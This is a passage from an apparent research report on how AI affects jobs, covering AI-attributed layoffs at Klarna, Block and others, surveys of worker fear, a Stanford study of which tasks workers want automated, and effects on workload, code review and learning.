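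### Four things an announcement can mean

The least common reason for large staff cuts seems to be that AI already does the work. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide for *Harvard Business Review* in December 2025, and only 2 percent said their organisation had made large staff reductions because of AI it had already put to use.

**The employer expects AI to do the work.** In the same survey, 60 percent of respondents said they had already reduced staff in anticipation of AI, about a third of them by a large amount. Procter & Gamble's target for 2030 must also rest partly on expectation, since nobody knows what the software will be able to do then. Cutting early is risky because, if the software falls short, the remaining staff have to absorb the work or the firm has to hire again. But a company that waits for proof may lose ground to rivals that don't,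 and setting a target several years away lets a company shrink by not replacing people who leave.

Some employers cut jobs to free up money for AI, so people can lose their jobs even if AI can't do any of their work. Andy Challenger, an outplacement executive, said in April that the money for the roles being cut was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing those roles. The software company Atlassian said in March 2026 that it was cutting about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its staff, partly to pay for investment in AI.

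Job cuts can pay one company's AI bills, but they save too little to finance the AI boom as a whole. Even if each of the 142,393 jobs cost its employer $200,000 a year, a generous assumption, cutting them all would save about $28 billion a year. Goldman expects global investment in AI to exceed $1 trillion this year.

**AI is a convenient explanation.** Critics use the term "AI washing" for blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. A chief executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that the company is modernising. Challenger's figures suggest that employers have relabelled some cuts. Employers attributed about 88,000 more cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. Technology companies made most of these announcements until November, but their total cuts rose by only about 25,000. Many of the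 cuts they now attribute to AI must therefore have replaced cuts they used to explain in other ways.

Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, doubts that automation alone explains the layoffs, because evidence that AI raises productivity at work is scarce. That overstates the lack of evidence, since experiments with customer support agents and consultants have found gains. But the GenAI Adoption Tracker puts the time AI saves at 2.2 percent of all working hours, so when a company dismisses a tenth of its staff and says AI has made them unnecessary, the explanation is hard to believe unless its savings are far above average.

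Employers can also have reasons to play down AI's role in job cuts, since staff who expect AI to replace them may not help to introduce it. When Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, its head of human resources wrote about how AI was transforming business. But two days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were about the company's culture and not really about AI, at least for now.

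These motives often mix, and outsiders can seldom tell them apart when cuts are announced. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast advise employers to name the work that AI will change. Employees can also ask which work that is, and later events can help show whether AI was the reason for the cuts.

| Reason for the cut | What one would expect to see in the next year or two |
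|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Output and service hold up without new hires or contractors |
| The employer expects AI to do it | Remaining staff take on more, and the firm rehires if the software disappoints |
| The money is going to AI | AI spending rises by a similar sum, and cuts also hit jobs with little exposure |
| AI is a convenient explanation | The firm names no tasks, and its sales had fallen or its staff had grown unusually fast |

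### Klarna's assistant and its human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known case of an assistant taking over customer service. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of all its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and had cut the average time to resolve a customer's problem from 11 minutes to under 2, with customers as satisfied as before.

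Few of those 700 were employees Klarna dismissed, because outside contractors supplied most of its agents. Klarna's own workforce fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 two years later, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing. The company had largely stopped hiring, and most of the decline came from people leaving, so a count of layoffs would have missed nearly all of it.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human, starting with a small trial in which agents work remotely and choose their hours.

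Klarna never switched the assistant off, though many commentators took the new hiring as proof that the automation had failed. In November 2025 the company said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at the launch, and had saved $60 million. These are Klarna's own estimates, and it had an interest in impressing investors. Even so, they fit the view that the assistant took over most routine questions and Klarna then found it had cut too many of the staff who handled the rest. The new jobs are flexible and remote, and may offer less security than full-time posts.

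### Block's cut of nearly half its staff

Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, made one of the largest AI-attributed cuts of 2026. In February its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Dorsey wrote that the business was strong and that AI tools, combined with smaller teams, had changed how to run a company. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Block's share price rose sharply on the news.

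Block cut staff across the company at once, based on a judgement about what smaller teams with AI could do. Unlike Klarna, it did not point to a specific service that software had taken over. Block had also grown from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to more than 12,000 three years later. Dorsey later acknowledged that the company had hired too many people during the pandemic, partly by building separate organisations for its two main products.

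Both explanations are probably true in part. A company with duplicated departments could have cut many jobs without AI, and Block's remaining workforce is still one and a half times its 2019 size. But overhiring does not explain why the cut was so large, or why it came in 2026, after Block had already reduced its staff from the peak. The rise in Block's share price also showed executives at other companies that investors may reward a large cut presented as a move to AI, whether or not the software is ready.

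Dorsey's forecast has not come true so far. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, lists Block, Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that made large AI-related job cuts this year. But total announced cuts in the United States are down 41 percent from 2025. Much of that drop is due to the end of mass federal dismissals, though cuts outside government are also down by more than a fifth.

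### What executives expect and what workers report

Executives in broader surveys report much smaller effects on jobs than the announcements suggest. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, more than 80 percent said that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Employees in a separate survey expected it to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

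If the executives' forecast held for the roughly 135 million private-sector employees in the United States, it would mean about 950,000 fewer jobs over three years, or 26,000 a month. That is twice the rate at which employers have announced AI-related cuts this year, but firms could make much of the reduction by hiring less.

These answers seem to contradict Davenport and Srinivasan, who found that 60 percent of organisations had already cut staff in anticipation of AI. The results differ partly because that figure counts organisations, however few jobs each one cut. Yotzov and colleagues also designed their survey to represent firms in general, including the many that hardly use AI, while a business magazine's survey is likely to attract executives with a particular interest in it. The 0.7 percent figure is the better guide to the economy as a whole, but the magazine's survey may be more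 relevant to someone at a large company with an ambitious AI programme.

In a 2026 YouGov survey, only 3 percent of workers said they had lost a job to AI. That share of the roughly 160 million employed Americans would be almost 5 million people, more than twenty times the number of cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. Some of the difference could be real losses that layoff counts miss, such as when a freelance illustrator's clients switch to an image generator. But dismissed employees often have to guess why they were let go, and a few careless answers can easily produce a figure this low. The survey is therefore better evidence that such losses are still uncommon than of their exact number.

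### Whether the layoffs are only late

Goldman's economists think the larger cuts are still to come. Their latest forecast is that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). One of the economists, Joseph Briggs, found that companies have historically waited for economic downturns to lay off workers because of automation. In good times, an employer can avoid the cost and bad feeling of dismissals by leaving posts empty, but in a recession it has to cut staff anyway and can choose the jobs that software has made less necessary.

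*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects firms to keep hiring little and dismissing few for another year. Sceptics reply that managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. For example, a manager who wants a large team for the status it brings has no reason to shrink it just because an AI assistant could do some of the work. But recessions tend to override such preferences, so this objection is more relevant to the timing of cuts than to their eventual size.

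If Briggs is right, today's low layoff rate offers exposed workers little reassurance about the next recession. In a recession, it would also be harder than it is now to tell which job cuts AI had caused, because employers would have both falling sales and better software as reasons to cut.

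## What do workers fear, and can employers foresee it?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but fewer than a third of workers worry that it will make their own job obsolete. Workers also fear lower pay, duller work, closer supervision and the loss of skills they spent years learning. Those in jobs more exposed to automation tend to worry more, though fears also vary with how an employer treats its staff. An employer can learn much of this before introducing a tool by asking workers about each of their tasks, as Stanford researchers did with 1,500 workers in 2025.

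### Fear for the economy and for one's own job

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone in March, 800 of them employed. Seventy percent of the adults thought advances in AI were likely to decrease the number of job opportunities for people, while 7 percent thought an increase was likely. Among those employed, 10 percent were very concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, 20 percent were somewhat concerned and 48 percent were not concerned at all.

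Other surveys show the same gap. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults about the number of American jobs over the next 20 years (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*), and Gallup asked about the next ten. Gallup also asks people whether they worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, as *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports. In February 2026, it asked 23,717 employees how likely they thought it was that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their job within five years. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) reports their answers, and Fortune (2026) gives the figure for the year before.

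| Survey | Belief or worry | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will decrease job opportunities | 56% (2025) | 70% |
| Pew Research Center | Fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% |
| Gallup | Fewer US jobs over 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% |
| Quinnipiac University | Concerned AI may make own job obsolete | 21% (2025) | 30% |
| Saad | Worried technology could make own job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% |
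| Kemp | Own job likely to go within five years | 15% (2025) | 18% |

All six figures have risen. The answers about people's own jobs depend so heavily on the wording that a headline about workers' fear could accurately cite either 30 percent or 3 percent. People can be "somewhat concerned" about something without thinking it likely. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis reports that only about 3 to 4 percent of workers in most of Gallup's surveys since 2023 have called losing their job to technology "very likely".

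People can reasonably expect fewer jobs overall while feeling safe in their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, most people would still keep theirs. But some people may be too optimistic about their own jobs. Among the Claude users in Anthropic's 2026 survey, 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, for whatever reason, while more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60 percent. Experienced staff have some reason to think juniors are at greater risk, since hiring has fallen mainly among the young, but the employment data don't suggest anything close to a 60 percent chance of dismissal within a year.

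Few workers say that AI has already cost them a job. When Gallup asked laid-off people in early 2026 to explain in their own words why they had lost their jobs, 1 percent gave AI or automation as the main reason. In *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now*, Dixon (2026) reports that 9 percent of workers in the YouGov survey credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, three times the share who said they had lost a job to it. But the survey included only people who had jobs, so it left out anyone who lost one to AI and is still looking.

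### Who is most afraid

In the Quinnipiac poll, 39 percent of employed women were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 23 percent of men. One likely reason is that women hold a larger share of the most exposed jobs, especially in offices. Among white-collar workers, 32 percent were concerned, compared with 22 percent of blue-collar workers. College graduates and people without a degree were equally concerned, at 30 percent.

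Young people are the most pessimistic about the job market but not about their own jobs. Of those born from 1997 onwards, 81 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, more than in any older group. Among those with a job, 26 percent were concerned about their own job, compared with 34 percent of employed millennials. The sample of young workers is small, so the difference from millennials could be chance. It may also arise because Quinnipiac University could ask only employed people about their own jobs. Young people who can't find work are counted only in the first figure, so the question about the whole economy may be the better measure of young people's personal fear.

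Young adults' pessimism is also fairly new. In 2024, 61 percent of adults under 30 told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs, compared with 66 percent of those in their thirties and forties. By June 2026, the shares were nearly equal, at 73 and 74 percent.

Lower-income workers are more likely to expect AI to harm their job prospects. In Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, a survey from late 2024, 37 percent of lower-income workers expected workplace AI to leave them with fewer job opportunities in the long run, compared with 26 percent of upper-income workers. Among education groups, the share was lowest for workers with postgraduate degrees, at 24 percent.

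Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and Americans' views of AI are not typical of the world. In a 37-country Gallup study, optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, but people in Western countries were much more worried. An international company that plans how to introduce AI based on attitudes at its American head office may misjudge its staff elsewhere.

### Fears about the jobs that remain

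Many people who expect to keep working fear that the work will get worse. In *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (October 2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 68 percent of American adults expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle. Sixty-two percent expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling, and 52 percent agreed that most workers would have little control over their futures. These predictions are about the whole economy, and people are more pessimistic about the economy than about themselves, so the share who fear low pay or boredom in their own job is probably smaller.

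Two thirds of workers in the same survey were comfortable using AI at work or would welcome it with more training. Half were extremely or very confident that they could adapt their skills to their current job, but only 40 percent were as confident that they could control their career path. Employers who offer only training may therefore miss part of the problem, because many workers doubt their influence over what happens more than their ability to learn.

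Workers also object to having software watch or direct them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80 percent of adults and 88 percent of white-collar workers would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule. In a December 2022 Pew survey, about eight in ten Americans expected employees to feel inappropriately watched if employers used AI to analyse how they do their jobs. An ordinary AI assistant can raise this fear too, because an employer that supplies one can usually log what staff ask it.

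Some people avoid AI because they value a skill they already have. A worker quoted by Fortune had taken the time to learn to make good PowerPoint slides and saw no need for help with them. Others worry that AI will keep them from learning new skills. There is some support for this in the trial where junior programmers with an assistant learned less about a new code library. By contrast, 68 percent of Anthropic's respondents reported that they learn more with AI, and those who handed over whole tasks reported learning at the same rate as everyone else. But people are poor judges of skills they are slowly losing, and Anthropic accepts that its data can't rule out such a loss.

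Experienced staff may fear that they are training their own replacements when a firm asks them to write down how they work, correct an assistant's drafts or let it learn from their records. The customer support tool that gave novices the best agents' phrases and solutions did not replace those agents, but it made their knowledge less scarce. A promise that nobody will lose their job does not fully address this fear, because workers whose knowledge is less scarce may also have less bargaining power over pay.

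### Are people who use AI more afraid of it?

Employers often hope that staff will worry less once they have tried the tool. In Pew's 2024 survey, workers who used AI in their job were about as pessimistic on balance about their opportunities as those who did not. Users were more likely to expect fewer opportunities for themselves (42 percent, compared with 30 percent of non-users), but also more likely to expect more (15 percent, compared with 5). Pessimists therefore outnumbered optimists by 27 points among users and 25 among non-users.

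Much of the remaining gap comes from the 21 percent of non-users who had not heard of AI in the workplace, whom Pew counted separately. Among non-users who had heard of it, about 38 percent expected fewer opportunities (30 ÷ 0.79), close to the 42 percent among users. Using AI at work seems to be associated more with stronger opinions in both directions than with greater pessimism.

Gallup's panel, which surveys many of the same people repeatedly, gives clearer evidence that AI users are more afraid of losing their jobs. Makridis found that people who use AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as those who use it a few times a month or year to fear losing their job within five years. Both groups know what AI is, so ignorance of AI can't explain the difference. Occupation could explain some of it, because frequent users tend to work in exposed office jobs.

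By contrast, Anthropic's survey, which linked Claude users' answers to records of how they use it, found that people who mostly hand over whole tasks were more optimistic about their jobs than people who work through tasks alongside the assistant. They were more optimistic about all six aspects of their jobs in the survey, including pay, job security and meaning, even though they expected AI to take on more of their work within a year. The difference was largest for pay and the ability to find a new job.

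Both results could come from how each survey selected its respondents. Suppose that among 100 workers who use AI at work, 40 chose to because they like it and 60 use it because their employer introduced it. If 8 of the enthusiasts and 34 of the others expect to have fewer opportunities, a survey of all 100 would find 42 percent, as Pew's did. A survey of an AI company's regular customers would reach mostly enthusiasts, so its figure would be closer to 20 percent (8 in 40). If the keenest enthusiasts also hand the most work to AI, automation and optimism will rise together in that survey, even if handing over work makes no one more optimistic.

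Anthropic's respondents were unusual. Many were programmers, only 12 percent were women, and the researchers left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the sample period. People who had lost their job to AI and cancelled their subscription could not take part. Anthropic tried to account for enthusiasm by adjusting for how long each person had used Claude, and the result hardly changed. But someone can use a product for two years without much liking it, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the bias.

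Pew also compared users with non-users, while Anthropic compared users with one another. Both findings could be right if trying AI makes people aware of the threat, and the few who learn to delegate large amounts of work to it then come to see it as an advantage. An employer that gives an assistant to its whole staff should expect reactions closer to those in the Pew and Gallup surveys, because most of its employees will not have chosen the tool.

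### Does fear follow exposure?

Workers' fears match researchers' exposure scores reasonably well. Makridis linked Gallup's respondents to Eloundou's scores for their occupations and found that workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to expect technology to eliminate their jobs. The difference began to widen in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic asked its respondents what share of their tasks AI could do unaided, and those in more exposed occupations gave higher answers. People in their first year of work put the share about 10 percentage points higher than people with at least 15 years of experience. Early-career workers, who belong to the group whose hiring has fallen most, were also the most worried about losing their jobs.

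Income does not fit this pattern. Workers in exposed jobs earn more on average, yet lower-income workers were the most likely to tell Pew that they expected fewer opportunities. They have less money to live on while they look for other work, so the same risk frightens them more. Exposure scores also cover only AI that works with language and data, so they cannot predict a warehouse worker's fear of robots.

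Exposure doesn't easily explain how quickly fear has grown either. The share of workers who told Quinnipiac University that AI might make their job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 percent in under a year, while the tasks that make up most jobs hardly changed. AI systems did become much better at those tasks, and news coverage may also have contributed. *AI & Jobs*, by the advocacy group TechEquity, reviewed 28 of the studies that news articles and opinion pieces cite most. Thirteen predicted or found significant displacement, 13 considered the effect unclear, and 2 expected new jobs to make up for the losses. TechEquity argues that the studies pointing to displacement get more news coverage although they tend to use weaker methods. TechEquity wants workers to see automation as a choice that employers make, but its count still suggests that staff may know mainly the more alarming half of the research.

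Accurate information about automation can make workers more worried. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Philipp Lergetporer, Katharina Wedel and Katharina Werner (2023) surveyed adults in Germany and told a random half the share of their occupation's work that machines could already do. People had on average underestimated this share beforehand, especially in the occupations where it was highest. The information made those who received it more concerned about their professional future. The study covered automation in general, not AI assistants, and news about AI may since have corrected some of the underestimates.

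Workers' fears also vary with what they see at their own firm. In Kemp's figures, 23 percent of employees whose organisation had adopted AI thought their job was likely to disappear within five years, compared with 18 percent of all employees. Among staff at organisations with 10,000 or more employees, 33 percent of those whose employer had adopted AI said it was reducing its workforce, compared with 23 percent of those whose employer had not adopted AI. Workers may fear for their jobs because colleagues are leaving, whether or not AI is the reason.

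Makridis also found that employees who strongly agree that their organisation cares about their wellbeing, or that they are treated with respect, were six to seven percentage points less likely to fear losing their job to technology. The difference was concentrated among frequent AI users. It remained when he followed the same workers over time, which rules out the explanation that some people are just more cheerful about everything, but a round of layoffs could still have made people feel both less respected and more afraid. Gallup sells management advice, so it has an interest in concluding that better managers are the remedy.

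### Asking before the tool arrives

Employers can't learn from general surveys which part of a particular job people would gladly give up. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding this out in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, the Stanford team recruited workers through the online platforms Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn and asked them about the computer-based tasks that O\*NET lists for their occupation. The final database covers 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks.

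Each session began with a short spoken interview about the person's work and their views on AI, since people explain more when they talk than when they type. Workers then confirmed which tasks they knew. For each one, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they worried about losing their job, before rating how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Separately, 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated how well current AI agents could do the tasks. At least two of them rated each task.

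Workers' average rating of how much they wanted a task automated was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1 percent of tasks. It was 4 or more for only 7 percent of tasks and 2 or less for only 6 percent. Where workers were at least moderately in favour, the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work, which they chose in 69 percent of responses. They chose repetitiveness in almost half and stress in a quarter. Workers in arts, design and media wanted the least automation, with average ratings above 3 for only 17.1 percent of their tasks. Several welcomed help with research or project management but wanted to keep the creative work for themselves.

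Shao and colleagues combined the two sets of ratings into four zones:

| | AI can already do the task | AI cannot do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want it automated** | "Green light": introduce AI here first | "R&D opportunity": worth developing |
| **Workers do not want it automated** | "Red light": expect resistance | "Low priority": leave alone |

Workers' wishes for automation were only weakly related to experts' ratings of what AI could do. The rank correlation was 0.17, where 1 would mean that both groups put the tasks in the same order. A firm that automates whatever is technically easiest will therefore often pick tasks its staff want to keep. The researchers also matched companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products could perform, and 41 percent of the matches were to tasks that workers did not want automated.

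The zones need updating because the experts judged the AI systems of early 2025. Agents have improved so much since then that many tasks must have moved from the right-hand column to the left. For some of these tasks, employers can now introduce tools that workers would welcome. Others have moved from "low priority" to "red light", so employers can now automate more of the work that people want to keep.

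In the study, workers and experts also rated how much human involvement each task needs, on a scale from H1, where the AI works alone, to H5, where it can't function without a person. H3, an equal partnership, was workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. They chose the same level for 26.9 percent and less for the remaining quarter. Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' higher ratings as a wish for more control. But the question was about how much collaboration would be needed to complete the task effectively, so the answers partly reflect what workers think AI can do. Some of the gap may exist because experts know the technology better or workers know the job better.

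Few workers raised the fear of losing their job when the interviewer asked an open question. In the spoken interviews, 28 percent expressed a fear or other negative feeling about using AI in their daily work. Of those, 45 percent distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23 percent feared replacement and 16 percent missed human qualities in it. So only about 6 percent of all participants mentioned replacement. In their ratings, workers were somewhat less keen to automate tasks where they worried about job loss, and enjoyment of the task had a slightly larger effect.

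The results for any individual task are rough, because workers gave only about eight ratings per task (7,016 in all) and the experts agreed with one another only moderately. People who take paid online surveys may also be more comfortable with technology than their colleagues. More fundamentally, workers' wishes about individual tasks don't show what they want for their whole job. A payroll clerk may want AI to do any one of ten tasks but not all ten, because no job would be left.

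An employer can repeat the exercise with its own job descriptions in a few weeks. It would also need to ask what workers think will happen to them if the tool takes over the task, which the Stanford survey did not ask. A clerk may be glad to lose the data entry if the time saved goes to helping customers, but oppose it if the employer uses that time to shrink the department. The employer can tell the clerk which to expect only if it has already decided what to do with the time, and asking the question may force it to decide.

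Workers are less likely to answer honestly when the person asking also decides who keeps their job. Shao and colleagues warn that workers may hold back because they fear for their jobs or suspect surveillance, and their own participants were talking to a university rather than their employer. In a department of ten, managers can often guess who wrote an anonymous comment, so an outside researcher or an elected employee representative may learn more. Asking workers about their colleagues may also help, since people seem more willing to predict trouble for others than for themselves. Makridis suggests watching engagement scores for early signs of anxiety, but scores fall for many reasons, and by the time they do, the tool is usually in place.

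Shao and colleagues did not test whether firms that follow workers' wishes get better results. That depends on how much influence staff have over the decision once they have been asked. But asking workers what they want would be an improvement for many employers. Reese (2026), in *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing, and Employers Aren't Preparing Employees*, reports on a national survey by the nonprofit Jobs for the Future, which found that workers' anxiety was rising while employers offered too little training or guidance.

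### What fear does to workers

Workers who come to fear for their jobs also become less engaged and more burned out. Gallup surveys the same panel of people repeatedly, so Makridis could compare each worker's answers when they thought technology was likely to eliminate their job with their answers when they did not. When afraid, they scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on engagement and 0.18 higher on burnout, and were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job. A fall of 0.20 standard deviations would move an employee from the middle of the engagement ranking to about the 42nd percentile. That is a modest drop for one person, but it could matter to an employer if a fifth of the staff are afraid.

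These results are still correlations. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of personality and of anything else about them that stays the same, but not the effect of events. A hostile new manager might make somebody both exhausted and afraid of being replaced, and exhaustion alone can make the future look worse. Some people who look for another job will also end up staying, because people in exposed occupations are taking longer to find work.

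Research on job insecurity suggests that long-lasting fear may also harm physical health. *Perceived Job Insecurity as a Risk Factor for Incident Coronary Heart Disease* (Marianna Virtanen and colleagues, 2013) combined 13 studies, none of them about AI, that followed about 174,000 people for an average of nearly ten years. People who felt insecure in their jobs were 32 percent more likely to develop heart disease than others of the same age. After the researchers adjusted for income, smoking and other risks, the difference fell to 19 percent and was barely statistically significant. Poorer people have both less secure jobs and worse health, which explains much of the 32 percent difference and perhaps some of the remaining 19 percent.

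Fear can also lead people to prepare. In the German experiment, information about automation raised willingness to take further training by about 5 percentage points among people in highly automatable occupations. The information caused this increase, but willingness here means what people said they would do. An employer that hides its plans to avoid alarming staff may also take away their reason to retrain while they still have time.

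Some workers respond by hiding their use of AI. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn of 31,000 people in 31 countries, about half of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and about half worried that using it for such tasks made them look replaceable. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covering 47 countries, found that more than half of employees who used AI at work had avoided revealing it. Workers may also hide it because their company bans it or because they want to keep the time they save. Whatever the reason, the employer doesn't know to check the work for typical AI errors, and its figures understate how much staff use AI.

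Experiments show that workers have some reason to expect disapproval for using AI. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI*, by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University (2025), reports four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. In the first, people imagined using either an AI tool or ordinary dashboard software at work. Those assigned AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and more replaceable, and they were less willing to tell their manager about the tool. In the second, participants read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated those who used AI as lazier and less competent, as participants in the first had expected.

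The other two experiments tested when the penalty disappears. In a simulated hiring task, managers who did not use AI themselves were less likely to choose a candidate who used it every day, while managers who used it often preferred such a candidate. In the last experiment, participants no longer rated a worker lower for using AI when it was clearly useful for the job. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the mention of AI caused the harsher ratings. But they did not assign managers to use AI, so the difference between managers who use it and those who don't is a correlation. The participants were also judging strangers, at a time when fewer people used AI at work. A manager who has worked with someone for years has better evidence of whether they are lazy.

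## What happens to the work of those who keep their jobs?

Most employees whose firms introduce an AI assistant keep their jobs, but their work changes. Some save time and can keep it for themselves, while others take on more tasks or have to correct what colleagues produced with AI. People who let an assistant do unfamiliar work learn less from that work. Employers also gain new records of what their staff do all day. There is less evidence on these changes than on employment, and much of it comes from software companies.

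### Does the time saved become free time?

A 2026 field study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found that AI made work more intense. For eight months, Ye regularly visited a US technology company with about 200 employees, sitting in on meetings and conducting more than 40 interviews across departments. In an interview with Counts for the university's business school, Ye described three changes. Employees took on work that someone else used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the day lost some of its natural breaks. They also kept several tasks going at once, for example by reviewing code while an AI agent worked in the background.

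Managers often hadn't asked for the extra effort. Employees described a sense of momentum while using the tools, but looking back on their work as a whole, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye worries that employers will come to treat this effort as normal and then expect more. The study covers one company and has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that made people busy there.

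Time diaries from across the United States suggest a similar pattern. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) matched about 250,000 daily diaries from 2004 to 2023 with scores for how exposed each person's occupation was to AI. People in more exposed occupations worked longer and had less leisure, and the difference grew after ChatGPT's release. They gave up time with other people but kept their screen time. However, the diaries end in 2023, before most employers used assistants seriously, and office hours were changing for other reasons after the pandemic.

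In South Korea, by contrast, workers seem to have kept some of the time they saved for themselves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a survey of 5,512 workers, carried out for the country's central bank in mid-2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week estimated that it cut their working time by 3.8 percent, though about half had saved little or nothing. People who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the saved time for leisure on the job. Their figures support this only in part, because a saving of 3.8 percent is well over an hour in a full-time week, while the share of time at work that users spent idle rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour.

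The Korean and American results can both be right, because how workers use saved time depends on who controls the workload. An employee with a fixed quota can finish early and rest until a manager raises the quota. Employees at a growing technology company always have more to do. Jiang and colleagues found longer hours especially where workers had little bargaining power and where AI made them easier to monitor. Management therefore explains much but not all of the extra work, since the employees Ye observed sent prompts over lunch without being told to.

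### Work that moves to someone else

An employee can also save time by leaving a colleague with more to do. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* defines workslop as AI output that looks finished but is unhelpful or wrong. BetterUp, a coaching company, and a Stanford laboratory surveyed more than 1,000 American desk workers in September 2025. Forty percent thought they had received workslop in the past month, and 53 percent admitted that some of what they sent might be workslop. Recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes dealing with each case, and about half thought less of the sender's ability.

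BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee, which is probably far too high. Respondents estimated that each case took only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work without AI. If only those 20 minutes count as a loss, the cost falls to about $34. BetterUp also sells coaching as a remedy, and people may label any bad work from a colleague as AI output.

Better evidence comes from software development, where programmers normally check one another's code before the company uses it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They asked those with enough experience how reviewing had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI.

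| Change since colleagues began using AI | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with the volume of reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| The code sent for review is too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author can't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review is less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Reviewing is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Reviewing feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
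| Reviewing is more about design and purpose | 71% | 14% |

Using AI to review code did not solve the problem. Most developers who tried it said it made their reviews better and faster, but they found it no easier to keep up than those who had not. Only 9 percent of the developers sent the survey answered it, and they were comparing the present with the past from memory.

In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) used project records rather than people's memories. They studied Microsoft's open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, before and after the June 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Copilot supported only some programming languages, so they could compare projects in those languages with the rest. Occasional contributors submitted more code, and that code needed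 more rework. The experienced core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code and wrote 19 percent less of their own. The 2021 tool only suggested code as people typed, while agents can now produce far more code for someone to check.

The imbalance starts because the AI tool makes writing code much faster than checking it. Managers then decide whether checking counts as work. One developer told Newman and colleagues that performance reviews may reward merging three pieces of code a week but give no credit for checking other people's code. Developers thought it helped most when the company gave reviewers time and support, and when authors had to check their own code before sending it.

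### Do people learn less with an assistant?

Shen and Tamkin designed their trial with 52 programmers mainly to measure learning. The participants were all new to the code library, but more than half had at least seven years' programming experience. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of the participants worked with a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because those without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. People also need this skill to check an assistant's code.

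Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with an assistant by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
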